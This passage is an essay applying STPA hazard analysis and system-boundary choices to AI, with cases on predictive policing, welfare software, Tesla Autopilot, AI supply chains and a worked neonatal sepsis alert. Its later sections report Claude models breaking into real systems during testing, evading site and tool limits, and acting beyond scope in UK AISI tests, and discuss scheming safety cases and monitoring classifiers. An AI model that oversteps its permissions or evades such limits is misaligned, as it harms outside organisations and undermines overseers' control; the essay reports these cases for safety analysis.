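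An analyst who drew the boundary around the model would have trouble listing this as a hazard. The state is that the model forecasts arrests accurately. Combined with uneven patrolling, this leads to a loss, because people in one neighbourhood face arrest more often than people who behave the same way in the other. But the model is meant to forecast accurately, so the state belongs to *M* and fails the second part of the definition, as "aircraft in flight" does.

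Dobbe suggests drawing the boundary to include the sources of the data and the setting in which the police use the tool. The analyst can then list a hazard such as "the force allocates patrols using records that mainly reflect where it patrolled before". This stays on the list because a police force can do its job without being in that state. The designers could respond by training the model on crimes that victims report instead of on arrests, or by excluding arrests that followed from the model's own forecasts. Neither change would fully solve the problem, since people in some neighbourhoods may be less willing to call the police. But designers are unlikely to consider either one if their analysis stops at the model.

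But Dobbe's example fits Leveson's rule only loosely. A software company does not supervise police officers, so if it is the only designer, much of what officers do is beyond the designer's control. The wider boundary fits the rule better if the police force also counts as a designer, since it can supply the data, configure the tool and set the patrol policy. An analyst therefore has to decide who the designers are before asking what they control. Dobbe accepts that developers will rarely control every condition that contributes to an accident. He adds that a hazard analysis is complete only if it also covers the surrounding institutions, so that somebody is responsible for the conditions developers do not control.

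Other researchers had also called for wider boundaries. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that computer scientists' habits of abstraction and modular design can make technical remedies for unfairness ineffective and sometimes dangerous. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) urged developers to extend their analysis to organisations and institutions. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes case studies in which analysts applying STPA to AI found that boundaries around controllable technical components were too narrow, so they drew them around the processes of developing and using the systems. This is better evidence against a common way of applying Leveson's rule than against the rule itself, which covers any condition designers can influence, technical or not.

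### Can designers draw the line to suit themselves?

Designers can abuse a rule that ties the boundary to control. If they want less responsibility, they can claim to control very little, or say a condition is beyond their control when they merely lack the time or money to change it.

The car industry once did something similar by leaving the car itself out of its formula for safety. Kroll and colleagues recall that before the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, the formula was "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement". Engineering meant the design of roads, and education and enforcement were meant to improve drivers. Nader drew attention to the "second collision", in which the people in a crashing car hit its interior. Seat belts do a great deal to prevent this.

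The carmakers' boundary would have failed Leveson's test, because a car's designers can change its interior. Critics can therefore use the test to make a good argument against a boundary like this one, but someone has to make that argument, and in this case it took an outsider.

Designers can also shift responsibility to the people who operate their products. Kroll and colleagues describe how factory owners and machine designers blamed early industrial injuries on careless workers. By 1915, a safety writer was recommending machines that would not proceed until the operator had performed the safe action, which made the worker's behaviour partly a matter of design. Kroll and colleagues see the older attitude returning when a hospital makes a nurse responsible for checking a medical chatbot, so that the nurse is blamed for not catching a recommended drug that could harm the patient.

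Leveson's method offers some protection against self-serving boundaries, mainly through its worst-case assumption. A chemical company gains nothing by leaving nearby housing out of its analysis, because it must then assume that people live at the fence. The loss stays on the company's list of losses to prevent, and the company has one fewer way to prevent it.

This protection works only when the system can do its job without entering the dangerous state. The model in the policing example could not, because its job was to make accurate forecasts. Leaving police behaviour outside the boundary therefore removed the hazard altogether, however badly the analyst assumed the police would behave. A company could deliberately shorten its list of hazards by describing its product's mission broadly enough to include the harmful state.

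The worst-case assumption also doesn't help with a loss that nobody has listed, and analysts can leave a loss off the list in good faith. For example, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyzes a generic frontier AI company that uses its own models to write code, and draws the boundary at the edge of the company. The six losses it lists are outcomes that the company's stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as the loss of intellectual property or of human control over the company's code. It counts loss of life, or of human control over critical infrastructure, as a loss to society, which it treats as a higher-level system. The analysts concede that this appears to understate the stakes, but argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. They also acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw the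 boundaries differently.

This argument is reasonable for hazards, since a company needs a list it can act on. It is weaker for losses, which can depend on conditions outside the boundary. The chemical plant's designers list the deaths of residents as a loss, although they don't control the wind or the housing. An AI company could likewise list deaths outside the company as losses and still limit its hazards to what it can change.

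Leveson also gives designers a duty to the people who control conditions outside the boundary. The plant's designers must give others the information they need to plan for an emergency, so they cannot ignore the conditions they have excluded. This duty can fail if the information is not detailed enough to use, or if the people who receive it do not act on it.

A Dutch case shows how little information a system's documentation can contain. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, a program that applies the rules on welfare benefits and advises a city's caseworkers on who is eligible. In a public register of algorithms, the city reported that it had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not what the assessments had found. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment and found no error rate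 in it. According to the document, errors did happen but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

The researchers then asked two municipal employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations to add to a map of the system. Someone from the ombudsman's office said the program might check applicants against out-of-date records. Civil society staff asked what was in the incident reports sent to the software company and whether anyone acted on them. From these contributions, de Troya and colleagues worked out how an applicant might wrongly lose benefits and be unable to contest the decision, and how the city might handle complaints one at a time and miss a pattern of errors.

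The researchers conclude that the register alone would not have revealed these hazards. That seems right, but they also had interviews and internal documents, so the study cannot show how much the outsiders' help contributed. The scenarios are hypothetical, and nobody took part as a benefit applicant. One of the ombudsman's staff doubted the whole approach, pointing out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

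As a remaining safeguard, Leveson says engineers should analyse the larger system. An organisation usually has the authority to do this for a spacecraft or an airline network, but many social systems have no such organisation. Leveson observes that these systems often evolve without anyone designing them. She describes a pharmaceutical industry in which everyone appears to mean well and responds to their own incentives, yet the combined result is not what is best for society. If an AI company leaves the largest losses to an analysis of society as a whole, it is unclear who will do that analysis. Kroll and colleagues add that any analysis is valid only within the frame its analysts have chosen, and that the more detailed it is, the more easily people mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

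These gaps are a reason not to leave the boundary entirely to the designers. In some fields the government already sets part of it. Leveson reports that the US Department of Defense requires the makers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including a nuclear explosion caused by an accident and inadequate security. A manufacturer cannot avoid considering these hazards by redefining its system. In most industries, though, the developer and its customers decide.

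There is also a case for involving people who have no stake in keeping the list short. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop AI models. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) argues that deciding which parts of the context matter is a political choice, and that analysts should examine where the boundary is and who put it there.

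Designers could make that examination easier by recording each contributing condition they leave outside the boundary, why they left it there, and which person or organisation could change it. Leveson and Thomas already ask analysts to document any losses they deliberately exclude, and the same record could include these conditions. A reviewer could then challenge a claim that the designers had no control, and see which conditions nobody had taken responsibility for.

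## What counts as control over an AI system

To apply Leveson's boundary rule to AI, an analyst needs to know what counts as "some control", which is often unclear. For example, developers can retrain a language model but cannot decide in detail what it learns, and a carmaker can tell drivers to watch the road but cannot make them do it.

### Four conditions for control

Dobbe takes four conditions from Leveson that a controller must meet to keep a process safe. The controller can be a person, an organisation or a program.

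1. Goal: the controller has objectives to meet and safety constraints to enforce.
2. Action: the controller can affect the state of the system.
3. Observability: the controller can find out what state the system is in, through feedback or measurement.
4. Model: the controller contains a model of the process, or is one, and so can anticipate how the process will respond.

A thermostat in a heated room meets all four conditions. It has a target temperature, a switch for the heating and a thermometer, and its design assumes that heating makes the room warmer. If somebody puts a lamp next to it, the lamp warms the thermometer, so the heating stays off and the room stays cold, although nothing has broken.

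Leveson attributes many accidents to a mismatch between the controller's model of a process and the process itself. The Mars Polar Lander is an example, as its software treated a signal from the legs as touchdown. Dobbe adds that people who work with an AI system need a model of its behaviour as well as of the process.

Dobbe uses the four conditions to explain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The risk classification system informed officials' decisions, so it had a means of action. But although the authorities had great power over families, they lacked control in Dobbe's sense, because the system relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not represent what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe argues that the model should have covered how such errors affect families' finances and health. The designers could then have written a constraint against unjustified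 accusations, backed by a proper way to contest them.

Dobbe's conditions describe whatever controls a running process, but a reviewer can also use them to test a designer's claim that something is outside its control. The reviewer can ask whether the designer has a constraint for that factor, and whether the designer can change the factor, check it and predict the result of a change.

A "no" to the second question counts for more than the others. A company without a constraint can adopt one, and a company without measurements can often start taking them. If none of its decisions would affect the condition, however, the condition really is outside its control. That gives three categories:

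- The designer controls a condition if it can set it, check it and predict the result.
- The designer influences a condition if it can shift it but cannot fully determine, observe or predict the outcome.
- A condition is outside the designer's control if nothing the designer does would change it.

If designers can influence a condition but not fully control it, the part they can influence belongs inside the system boundary. They have to assume the worst case for the part they can't influence.

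By this test, the boundary includes the accidental internet connection that let Claude models break into real companies' systems. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). Anthropic and the partner did not know about the connection, but between them they could have cut it.

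Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which the company found in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Control requires feedback while there is still time to act on it, and the August discovery came too late to stop the January test.

### Choosing the data but not what the model learns

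In *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon applied STPA to three real projects and had to decide what AI developers control. They chose projects that differed in how the AI learned and how much people took part in its decisions, and drew three boundaries for each project. They turned the experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

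| Project | What the AI does | Who decides in use | The three boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant sepsis alert, the Netherlands | A linear regression, which adds up weighted measurements, estimates the likelihood of late-onset sepsis in premature babies | A clinician | Collecting and processing data; developing and evaluating the model; clinical use |
| Insulin dosing, Canada | A program trained by reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for good results, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes | The program | Designing and training the program in simulation; running it in an artificial pancreas; patient care |
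| Text-to-image generation | A model makes pictures from written prompts, for example for a video storyboard | The artist | Processing training data; combining the model with filters in a public demo; the artist's use |

Rismani and her colleagues drew the nine boundaries around the processes in which people make decisions about an AI system, and none encloses just the trained model. Developers decide how to process the data, which architecture to use, how to evaluate the results, how to combine several models and what users can do through the interface. People on the projects said that they had limited insight into and control over a model's learned internal representations, so a boundary drawn tightly around the model would contain little that anyone could adjust directly.

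The analysis of training data for text-to-image models used such a boundary and identified 22 unsafe control actions, many of them failures of coordination between the product team and the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements. In one scenario, the ethical and legal team has too many reviews to finish, so its requirements arrive late and the product team processes the data with outdated filters. The data may then contain harmful images or leave out some groups of people. Testing the finished model might reveal the harmful images, but it would not show that the reviewers had been overloaded.

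For the insulin program, the analysts separated the design of the reward from the doses the program later gives. A developer who rewards quick falls in blood glucose may get a program that neglects the patient's long-term health. The developer controls the reward and influences the dosing policy the program learns from it. The same is true of training data and what a model learns from them, so developers have some control over learning. They can change the data, train again and test the result, but they cannot write the learned behaviour line by line.

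The strength of this argument depends on the kind of model. Developers can read the weight that a linear regression gives to each measurement, so drawing a boundary around the sepsis model itself would be less of a mistake than drawing one around an image generator.

The insulin program also shows that control can pass to software once a system is running. In the artificial pancreas, a sensor measures glucose, the learned program sets the dose, and a pump delivers it. The patient takes no active part, and the program gets information about the patient only through the sensor. If the sensor fails or takes readings at the wrong rate, the program loses observability but can still set doses. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions, nearly all of which involved delivering too much or too little insulin.

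In PHASE, analysts draw the system's boundary by considering what designers control, how much information the analysts have, and what regulations require. The researchers also asked the people involved where they could exercise control. Both are sensible ways to begin, but a company could shrink the boundary by disclosing little. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that analysts can choose to leave out social elements. They suggest having several different analysts do the work and compare their lists.

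### Open-ended uses and changing roles

Artists, advertisers and people spreading false news can all use an image generator. The PHASE researchers found the boundary "use of the demo" too vague to determine whether anyone inside it controlled a given hazard. They narrowed it to making and publishing a storyboard for a video. Within this boundary, people can control the spread of false or harmful content through the prompt, the safety filters and the decision to publish.

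The narrow boundary makes the analysis possible but limits it to one use. Knowing the hazards of a storyboard does little to identify those of a fake photograph of a riot, and the company behind a general-purpose model cannot analyse every use this way. It can analyse what many uses share, such as the filters, and leave the details to whoever uses the model for a particular purpose. This works only if those later users do their own analysis and have the information they need for it.

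An AI system's place in the control structure can also change when the software does not. If doctors may use the sepsis alert as they see fit, the alert is feedback and the doctors remain in charge. If a hospital requires doctors to follow it, the software constrains what they do and is effectively their controller. Analysts using PHASE are meant to model these arrangements separately, and the researchers drew a different diagram for each.

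The hospital decides whether doctors must follow the alerts, possibly long after the developers have finished. If the developers assumed that a doctor would weigh every alert, a hospital that makes the alerts compulsory is running a different system from the one they analysed. The developers could guard against this by analysing both arrangements from the start, or by stating which one their analysis covers.

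### Who controls what in the supply chain

Many organisations that use AI did not train the model they rely on. A model provider trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. An integrator builds a product around somebody else's model by adding software such as instructions, memory, tools and screens. A deployer uses the product in its own work. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

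The table sorts some typical conditions for three separate companies. Contracts and product settings can alter the entries, and a company's legal duties may not match what it can change.

| Condition | Model provider | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Controlled | Outside for the purchased model; controlled for any further training of its own | Outside, unless it supplies records for training |
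| Thresholds, such as the score that sets off an alert | Influenced, through default filters | Controlled | Controlled if the product offers the setting; otherwise influenced, through requests to the integrator |
| Interface | Influenced, through the kinds of output the model can give | Controlled | Influenced, through its choice and configuration of the product |
| Tool permissions | Influenced, through the kinds of tool use the model supports | Controlled, within what the deployer grants | Controlled, through the accounts and data it opens to the product |
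| User behaviour | Influenced, by training the model to refuse some requests | Influenced, through warnings, checks and lockouts | Influenced, through staff training, workload and rules |
| Model updates | Controlled | Influenced, by choosing when to switch while the old version is available | Outside, apart from the choice to stop using the product |
| Attackers | Whether they attack is outside; how easily they can manipulate the model is influenced | Whether they attack is outside; which tools a manipulated model can use is controlled | Whether they attack is outside; which accounts and data they could reach is controlled |

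The last row separates whether an attack happens from how much damage it does. No company can decide whether somebody will attack, so all three have to assume that somebody will. They can still limit the damage, so their lack of control over attackers doesn't excuse giving an AI agent the password to every account.

All three companies influence user behaviour but none controls it, so each can easily leave the problem to the others. A provider can also update the model, the most important part of the product, after the deployer has finished its analysis. PHASE treats such updates as a source of loss scenarios that STPA does not usually consider, because engineers have mostly applied STPA to systems with fixed capabilities.

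Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, considered a fictional company, RobotCorp, that buys its model. RobotCorp's robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. The company wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for these robots, and it would be both the integrator and the deployer.

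The researchers put the configured agent inside the boundary, meaning the model, RobotCorp's surrounding software, and the permissions RobotCorp grants. They also included monitoring of generated code and of other computer systems the agent might attack, as well as changes to the robots that would limit the harm if bad code got through. They treated the base model, as Google supplies it, as part of the environment.

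Gemini writes the code, but it is left out of the system because RobotCorp cannot change how Google trained it. RobotCorp can decide what the agent may access, who checks its work and how a robot behaves when its software is wrong. Under Leveson's rule, putting the model in the environment also means assuming the worst about it, so RobotCorp's safeguards would have to work even if the model wrote harmful code on purpose.

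The researchers' argument mostly follows this logic, because it relies more on safeguards than on claims about what the model cannot do. However, they kept one branch claiming that the model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals, though they intended to remove that branch. They also left unresolved the serious objection that the agent might act faster than its overseers could respond.

The fictional RobotCorp first planned to allow company-wide general use of the model, but the researchers could not make a safety argument for that. They limited the plan to a coding agent for product developers, then widened the system to include the whole software development process and the robots' surroundings, which gave them more places to put safeguards. Even so, they scaled back the decision from deploying the agent to investing in safeguards and evidence, and nobody tested whether the safeguards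 would work.

The paper's treatment of updates shows how a company can gain control over the effect of something it cannot prevent. The safety claim covers three months, and RobotCorp does not decide when Google releases a new model. If Google replaced Gemini 2.5 with a version 2.6, the new agent would not be allowed to merge code into RobotCorp's products until RobotCorp had validated it.

RobotCorp's safety team began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six external reviewers praised it as unusually explicit but could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model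 alone or also included its surrounding software, memory, tools and guardrails.

The reviewers had the same trouble with the environment. The case covered "internal deployment", which could have meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, so the company may have had a clearer description that it did not publish.

These gaps matter because memory and tools can give a model abilities that it did not show in tests without them. Barrett and colleagues also point out that the argument assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. The scale of harm differed too, since the reviewers took "severe harm" to include losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

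The reviewers also disputed that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. In 2012, Knight Capital, a trading firm, released faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. This happened without any stealth because the software had access to the market and the ordinary checks failed. An integrator or deployer controls that kind of access even if it knows little about how the model works internally.

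Barrett and colleagues want model providers to supply the documents that makers of safety-critical parts already supply in other industries, such as railways. These would cover the conditions under which a safety claim holds, the ways the model can fail, and test results for a particular version. They would help integrators observe and predict the model's behaviour. Integrators still could not change what the model had learned, so the provider would have to remain responsible for that.

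### Drivers who ignore the instructions

A warning against misuse does not settle whether a company can control that misuse, as a fatal crash in Florida shows. Companies may be tempted to list misuse as outside their control, especially if they have given such a warning.

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston with Autopilot on. A tractor-trailer drove across the highway in front of him, the car did not brake, and Brown died. In its first statement, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The company stressed that drivers had to stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel.

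The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, acknowledged that both drivers made errors. But Dobbe quotes its finding that the design of Tesla's automation "permitted the car driver's overreliance on the automation". The design let a driver disengage for long periods and use the feature in ways that contradicted Tesla's guidance. The Board also found that the system could not identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that Tesla had not designed it to.

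Tesla's guidance shows that its goal was for drivers to pay attention. The Board's finding concerns the means of action, because Tesla could replace a design that permits long periods of inattention with one that cuts them short, for example by slowing the car when the driver stops responding. Tesla could therefore influence Brown's attention, and the part of it that depended on the car's design belonged inside the boundary.

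Tesla's designers could determine when the automation would operate and what it would do if the car's driver stopped taking part, but that does not make the company responsible for everything that happened. They could not make the truck driver give way, so they had to assume that a truck might cross. They also could not guarantee that the car's driver would pay attention, since people can find ways around attention checks.

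Design also affects less obvious kinds of misuse. The PHASE guideline includes a teaching example about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In the example, a judge enters incorrect information, and the software returns a score without feedback on data quality. The designers cannot control what the judge enters, but they can add a check for missing or implausible entries.

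### Restricting operation to gain control

Dobbe draws two lessons from the Williston crash. Designers need to keep drivers from disengaging for long periods. They also need either a vision system that can detect predictable events, such as a crossing truck, or limits that restrict the system to situations where its errors cannot lead to a hazard.

The limits increase the designers' control without improving the vision system at all. No carmaker decides whether trucks cross a highway, but a carmaker can program a feature to switch on only where the map shows a road without crossing traffic. This changes *M*, the set of states that the mission requires. Let *a* be the state "automation active on a road with crossing traffic":

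> Mission "operate on any highway": *a* is in *M*, so *a* is not a hazard
>
> Mission "operate only on highways without crossing traffic": *a* is not in *M*, so *a* is a hazard

Under the first mission, the designers have to make the car cope with every crossing truck, whereas under the second they can also prevent the dangerous state by keeping the automation off.

The designers still have to enforce the narrower mission. A written restriction gives them a goal but not the observability to tell whether the system stays within it. A car needs an accurate map and a reliable position to determine which road it is on. In the RobotCorp exercise, the researchers proposed keeping the coding agent away from the company's safety and cybersecurity teams, but noted that somebody might use it there undetected.

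Developers have begun to restrict AI agents in a similar way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October or earlier in which Claude acted on real websites in unintended ways. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to avoid limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

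Anthropic does not run these websites, so it cannot fix their flaws or choose which forms they contain, but it can decide whether a model under test may reach them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If the restriction holds, a model cannot submit a form to a real agency during a test, even if it would otherwise do so.

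The earlier break-ins showed that a test can be online when everyone believes it is offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier, a program that sorts actions into types as they happen. If a model unexpectedly gains internet access or aggressively probes its test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This provides timely feedback, which the transcript searches could not. Anthropic also found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised outside systems.

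The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately enabled internet access when it tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, as was its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped enabling access by default. This changed only the constraint, since the institute already knew that the tests were online and had the power to disconnect them.

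Testing a model without the live web reveals less about how it will behave there, and restrictions like these protect outsiders only during the tests. Anthropic's report covered internal use as well as evaluations, and the suspension applies to evaluations. A company that sells a browsing agent cannot disconnect it from the web without defeating its purpose, so it has to restrict something narrower, for instance by requiring a person's approval before the agent submits a form.

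## A worked example: an infection alert in a neonatal ward

Premature babies are prone to late-onset sepsis, which begins after the first days of life. Its early signs resemble common problems of prematurity, so doctors often have to decide on antibiotics before they know whether a baby is infected. Software may be able to detect the signs sooner from the heart rate and blood oxygen readings that bedside monitors already collect. *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations* (Kumar, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which an older heart-rate monitor reduced deaths among very small babies.

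An infection alert is simple enough to take through all four steps of STPA. The idea for this example comes from the sepsis project in *From Silos to Systems*, but the ward is fictional and its numbers are invented. Figures from real studies appear with the study's name.

Suppose the ward has 20 babies. Each hour, the software calculates a risk score for each baby from recent readings and alerts the baby's nurse if the score crosses a threshold. Hospital rules give the nurse 30 minutes to examine the baby and report to a doctor. The doctor decides whether to order blood tests and antibiotics, and the ward aims to start antibiotics within two hours of the first signs of sepsis. A design team built the model and the alert screen. A separate supplier sells the alert to hospitals, runs the software and installs updates.

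### Step 1: losses and hazards

The hospital, its staff and the babies' parents agree on three losses:

1. A baby dies or suffers lasting injury from an infection.
2. A baby suffers harm from antibiotics it did not need.
3. Private medical data reach people who have no right to see them.

The list includes harm from antibiotics because they disrupt a baby's gut bacteria and, as Kumar and colleagues note, increase the risk of chronic immune and metabolic disease later in life. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) describes a pump that lets hospital patients control their own pain relief. He counts both injury and unrelieved pain as losses, so his hazards include both an overdose and an underdose of opioids. If overdose were the only hazard, a pump that delivered nothing would count as perfectly safe. Likewise, if missed infections were the only concern, the best alert would sound for every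 baby every hour.

The hazards depend on where the analyst draws the system boundary. If it contains only the model, which takes in readings and outputs a score, the two hazards are a low score for a baby with sepsis and a high score for a baby without it. In the worst-case environment, staff trust the score completely, so either error could lead to harm.

Widening the boundary to include the ward's staff and workflow adds three hazards:

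- Late treatment: a baby with sepsis has not started antibiotics within two hours of the first signs.
- Needless antibiotics: a baby receives antibiotics without an examination, or stays on them after tests have ruled out infection.
- Alert overload: more alerts are waiting than staff can answer in time.

A neonatal ward cannot do its job without treating some babies who turn out to be well, so the simpler wording "a baby receives antibiotics it does not need" would not work as a hazard. Doctors at St. Louis Children's Hospital, where Kumar and colleagues studied 191 evaluations for suspected sepsis, start antibiotics as soon as staff have taken samples, because laboratories incubate blood cultures for four days. Only 21 of the evaluations ended in a diagnosis of sepsis, though some of the other babies had different infections. The ward can still examine babies before treating them, and stop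 treating those who are well when the results come back.

At this boundary, the model's errors are possible causes of hazards rather than hazards themselves, because a nurse may still notice a sick baby whose score is low. A baby with sepsis can also get treatment too late even when the model flags the case correctly, if nobody responds to the alert. An analyst who looked only at the model would record that case as a success.

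Drawing the boundary around the hospital and its supplier adds two more hazards:

- Unchecked use: the alert runs on babies, monitors or a software version for which nobody has tested it.
- Data leak: a baby's data reach someone who has no right to see them.

Unchecked use can arise without anyone changing the software. Kumar and colleagues measured a baby's maturity by adding its age to the length of the pregnancy. At one threshold, their score picked out 92% of sepsis cases in babies below 32 weeks but only 20% in those at 36 weeks or more. The 20% is a rough figure because only five evaluations in the older group found sepsis. Still, an alert that works for a baby could fail for the same baby a few weeks later because the baby has matured.

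The table shows how the status of each condition changes as the boundary widens.

| Condition | Model alone | Model with ward staff and workflow | Hospital with supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score for a baby with sepsis | Hazard | Cause of late treatment | Cause of late treatment |
| High score for a baby without sepsis | Hazard | Cause of needless antibiotics and alert overload | Cause of needless antibiotics and alert overload |
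| Late treatment | Absent | Hazard | Hazard |
| Needless antibiotics | Absent | Hazard | Hazard |
| Alert overload | Absent | Hazard | Hazard, with more ways to prevent it |
| Unchecked use | Outside; assume the worst | Outside; assume the worst | Hazard |
| Data leak | Absent | Absent | Hazard |

The widest boundary gives more ways to prevent overload because hospital managers can hire nurses and the supplier can change how the software groups alerts, neither of which nurses on the ward can do.

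A boundary can also be too narrow in the other direction, leaving out the model and its data. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to doctors working with diagnostic AI and found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. They focused on the interaction and excluded data quality and algorithmic failures. An analysis of the ward with the same limits could reveal that nurses trust the alert too much, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the alert works badly on older babies. They also list a clinician relying too heavily on the system as a hazard. By Leveson and Thomas's checks, this is a cause, and the hazard would be a patient going untreated.

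### Ten false alerts a day

Two measures describe how well the model sorts babies. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases it detects, and specificity is the share of checks on babies without sepsis that correctly produce no alert. Suppose the specificity is 98%. Nearly all checks are on babies without sepsis, so the number of false alerts is about:

> 20 babies × 24 checks a day = 480 checks a day
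>
> 480 × 2% = 9.6 false alerts a day

This calculation assumes that 98% applies to each hourly check. If it applied to each baby's whole day, the ward would get 20 × 2% = 0.4 false alerts a day, or about three a week. A hospital has to ask a supplier what unit its specificity figure is based on. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* describes a sepsis model for general hospital patients that had a specificity of 87.6% when researchers counted each hospital stay once, with six false alerts for every true one. After the first two hours of a stay, only 1.7–2.9% of individual predictions set off an alert. The model would look much better to a buyer who saw only the figures for individual predictions.

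Ten false alerts a day seems plausible given results from real neonatal models. In *Clinical decision support for improved neonatal care*, 1.3% of 721,069 predictions crossed the alert threshold. A Dutch simulation, *Continuous prediction and clinical alarm management of late-onset sepsis* (2024), produced 1.15 alarms per baby per day, which would mean 23 a day on a ward of 20 babies.

Suppose one baby on the ward develops sepsis every ten days. If each detected case sets off a single alert, nurses answer 96 false alerts and at most one true one in that time, so about 1% of alerts are true. In the Dutch simulation, 9.9% were true, but 51 of its 119 babies had sepsis, a far higher share than on most wards.

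### A better model or a faster response

Suppose the model detects 90% of sepsis cases and staff act in time on 60% of true alerts. The share of cases that the alert helps them catch in time is:

> detection × timely response = 90% × 60% = 54%

The hospital could pay for a better model or for more nurses.

| Option | Detection | Timely response | Cases caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 90% | 60% | 54% |
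| Better model | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Faster response | 90% | 90% | 81% |

This comparison overstates the advantage of the faster response because it sets a rise of 30 percentage points against a rise of 5. Raising timely response by only 5 points would give 58.5%, slightly better than the improved model. The limit on each improvement matters more. Even a perfect model would catch only 60% of cases in time if timely response stayed at 60%, while a perfect response would catch 90% with detection still at 90%.

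Let *d* be the detection rate and *r* the rate of timely response. Each extra percentage point of detection raises the share of cases caught by *r* points, here 0.6, and each extra point of response raises it by *d* points, here 0.9. An improvement of a given size therefore helps more when it is made to the lower rate, which here is response. Improving detection would be the better choice if response were the higher rate, or if a point of response cost more than 1.5 times (0.9 ÷ 0.6) as much as a point of detection.

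That reversal could easily happen. Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023), in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, simulated hourly checks with a model developed in Utrecht. The model detected at least 47% of cases before doctors suspected them, with no more than three alarms a day. If detection on the fictional ward were 47% and timely response stayed at 60%, raising detection by one percentage point would help more than raising timely response by the same amount.

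The formula also assumes that all cases are equally severe, that alerts come early enough for treatment to work, and that staff never catch a case the model misses. The last assumption is easy to relax. If staff catch a share *s* of the missed cases in time without an alert, then:

> cases caught in time = *d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *s*

With *s* at 30%, the present arrangement catches 57% of cases, the better model 58.5% and the faster response 84%. The better model now adds only 1.5 percentage points, because staff would have caught some of the extra cases anyway. But *s* could fall after the hospital installs the alert, if nurses start to treat no alert as a sign that a baby is well.

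The formula's most doubtful assumption is that timely response stays the same when the number of false alerts changes.

### Turning the hazards into constraints

Turning the two model-only hazards into safety constraints would require the model to give a high score to every baby with sepsis and a low score to every other baby. No model can meet both constraints, because the signs of sepsis overlap with those of prematurity. Designers could set target error rates instead, but whether a 2% false alert rate is tolerable depends on the ward. If each alert takes a nurse 15 minutes, 9.6 alerts a day take 2.4 hours of nursing time.

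The other five hazards give constraints that the hospital and supplier can work towards. The last column covers what must happen if prevention fails.

| Hazard | Safety constraint | If it happens, then |
|---|---|---|
| Late treatment | A baby with sepsis must start antibiotics within two hours of the first signs | Staff must detect the delay and treat the baby at once |
| Needless antibiotics | A baby must receive antibiotics only after an examination and only until tests rule out infection | Staff must notice the error, stop any drug the baby does not need and watch for harm |
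| Alert overload | The number of waiting alerts must never exceed what staff can answer in time | Staff must learn of the backlog and see the babies at highest risk first |
| Unchecked use | The alert must run only on babies, monitors and software versions for which somebody has tested it | Staff must know that they cannot rely on the alert and must check those babies without it |
| Data leak | Only people with a right to a baby's data may receive them | The hospital must find and stop the leak, and tell the parents |

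### Step 2: the control structure

Leveson and Thomas build a control structure by giving each controller responsibilities, identifying the information it needs to carry them out, and finding feedback that would supply this information. In their example, an aircraft's brake controller has to release and reapply the brakes in a skid, so it needs to detect when the aircraft is skidding, which it can do from the wheel speeds.

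From the top down, the ward's control structure looks like this:

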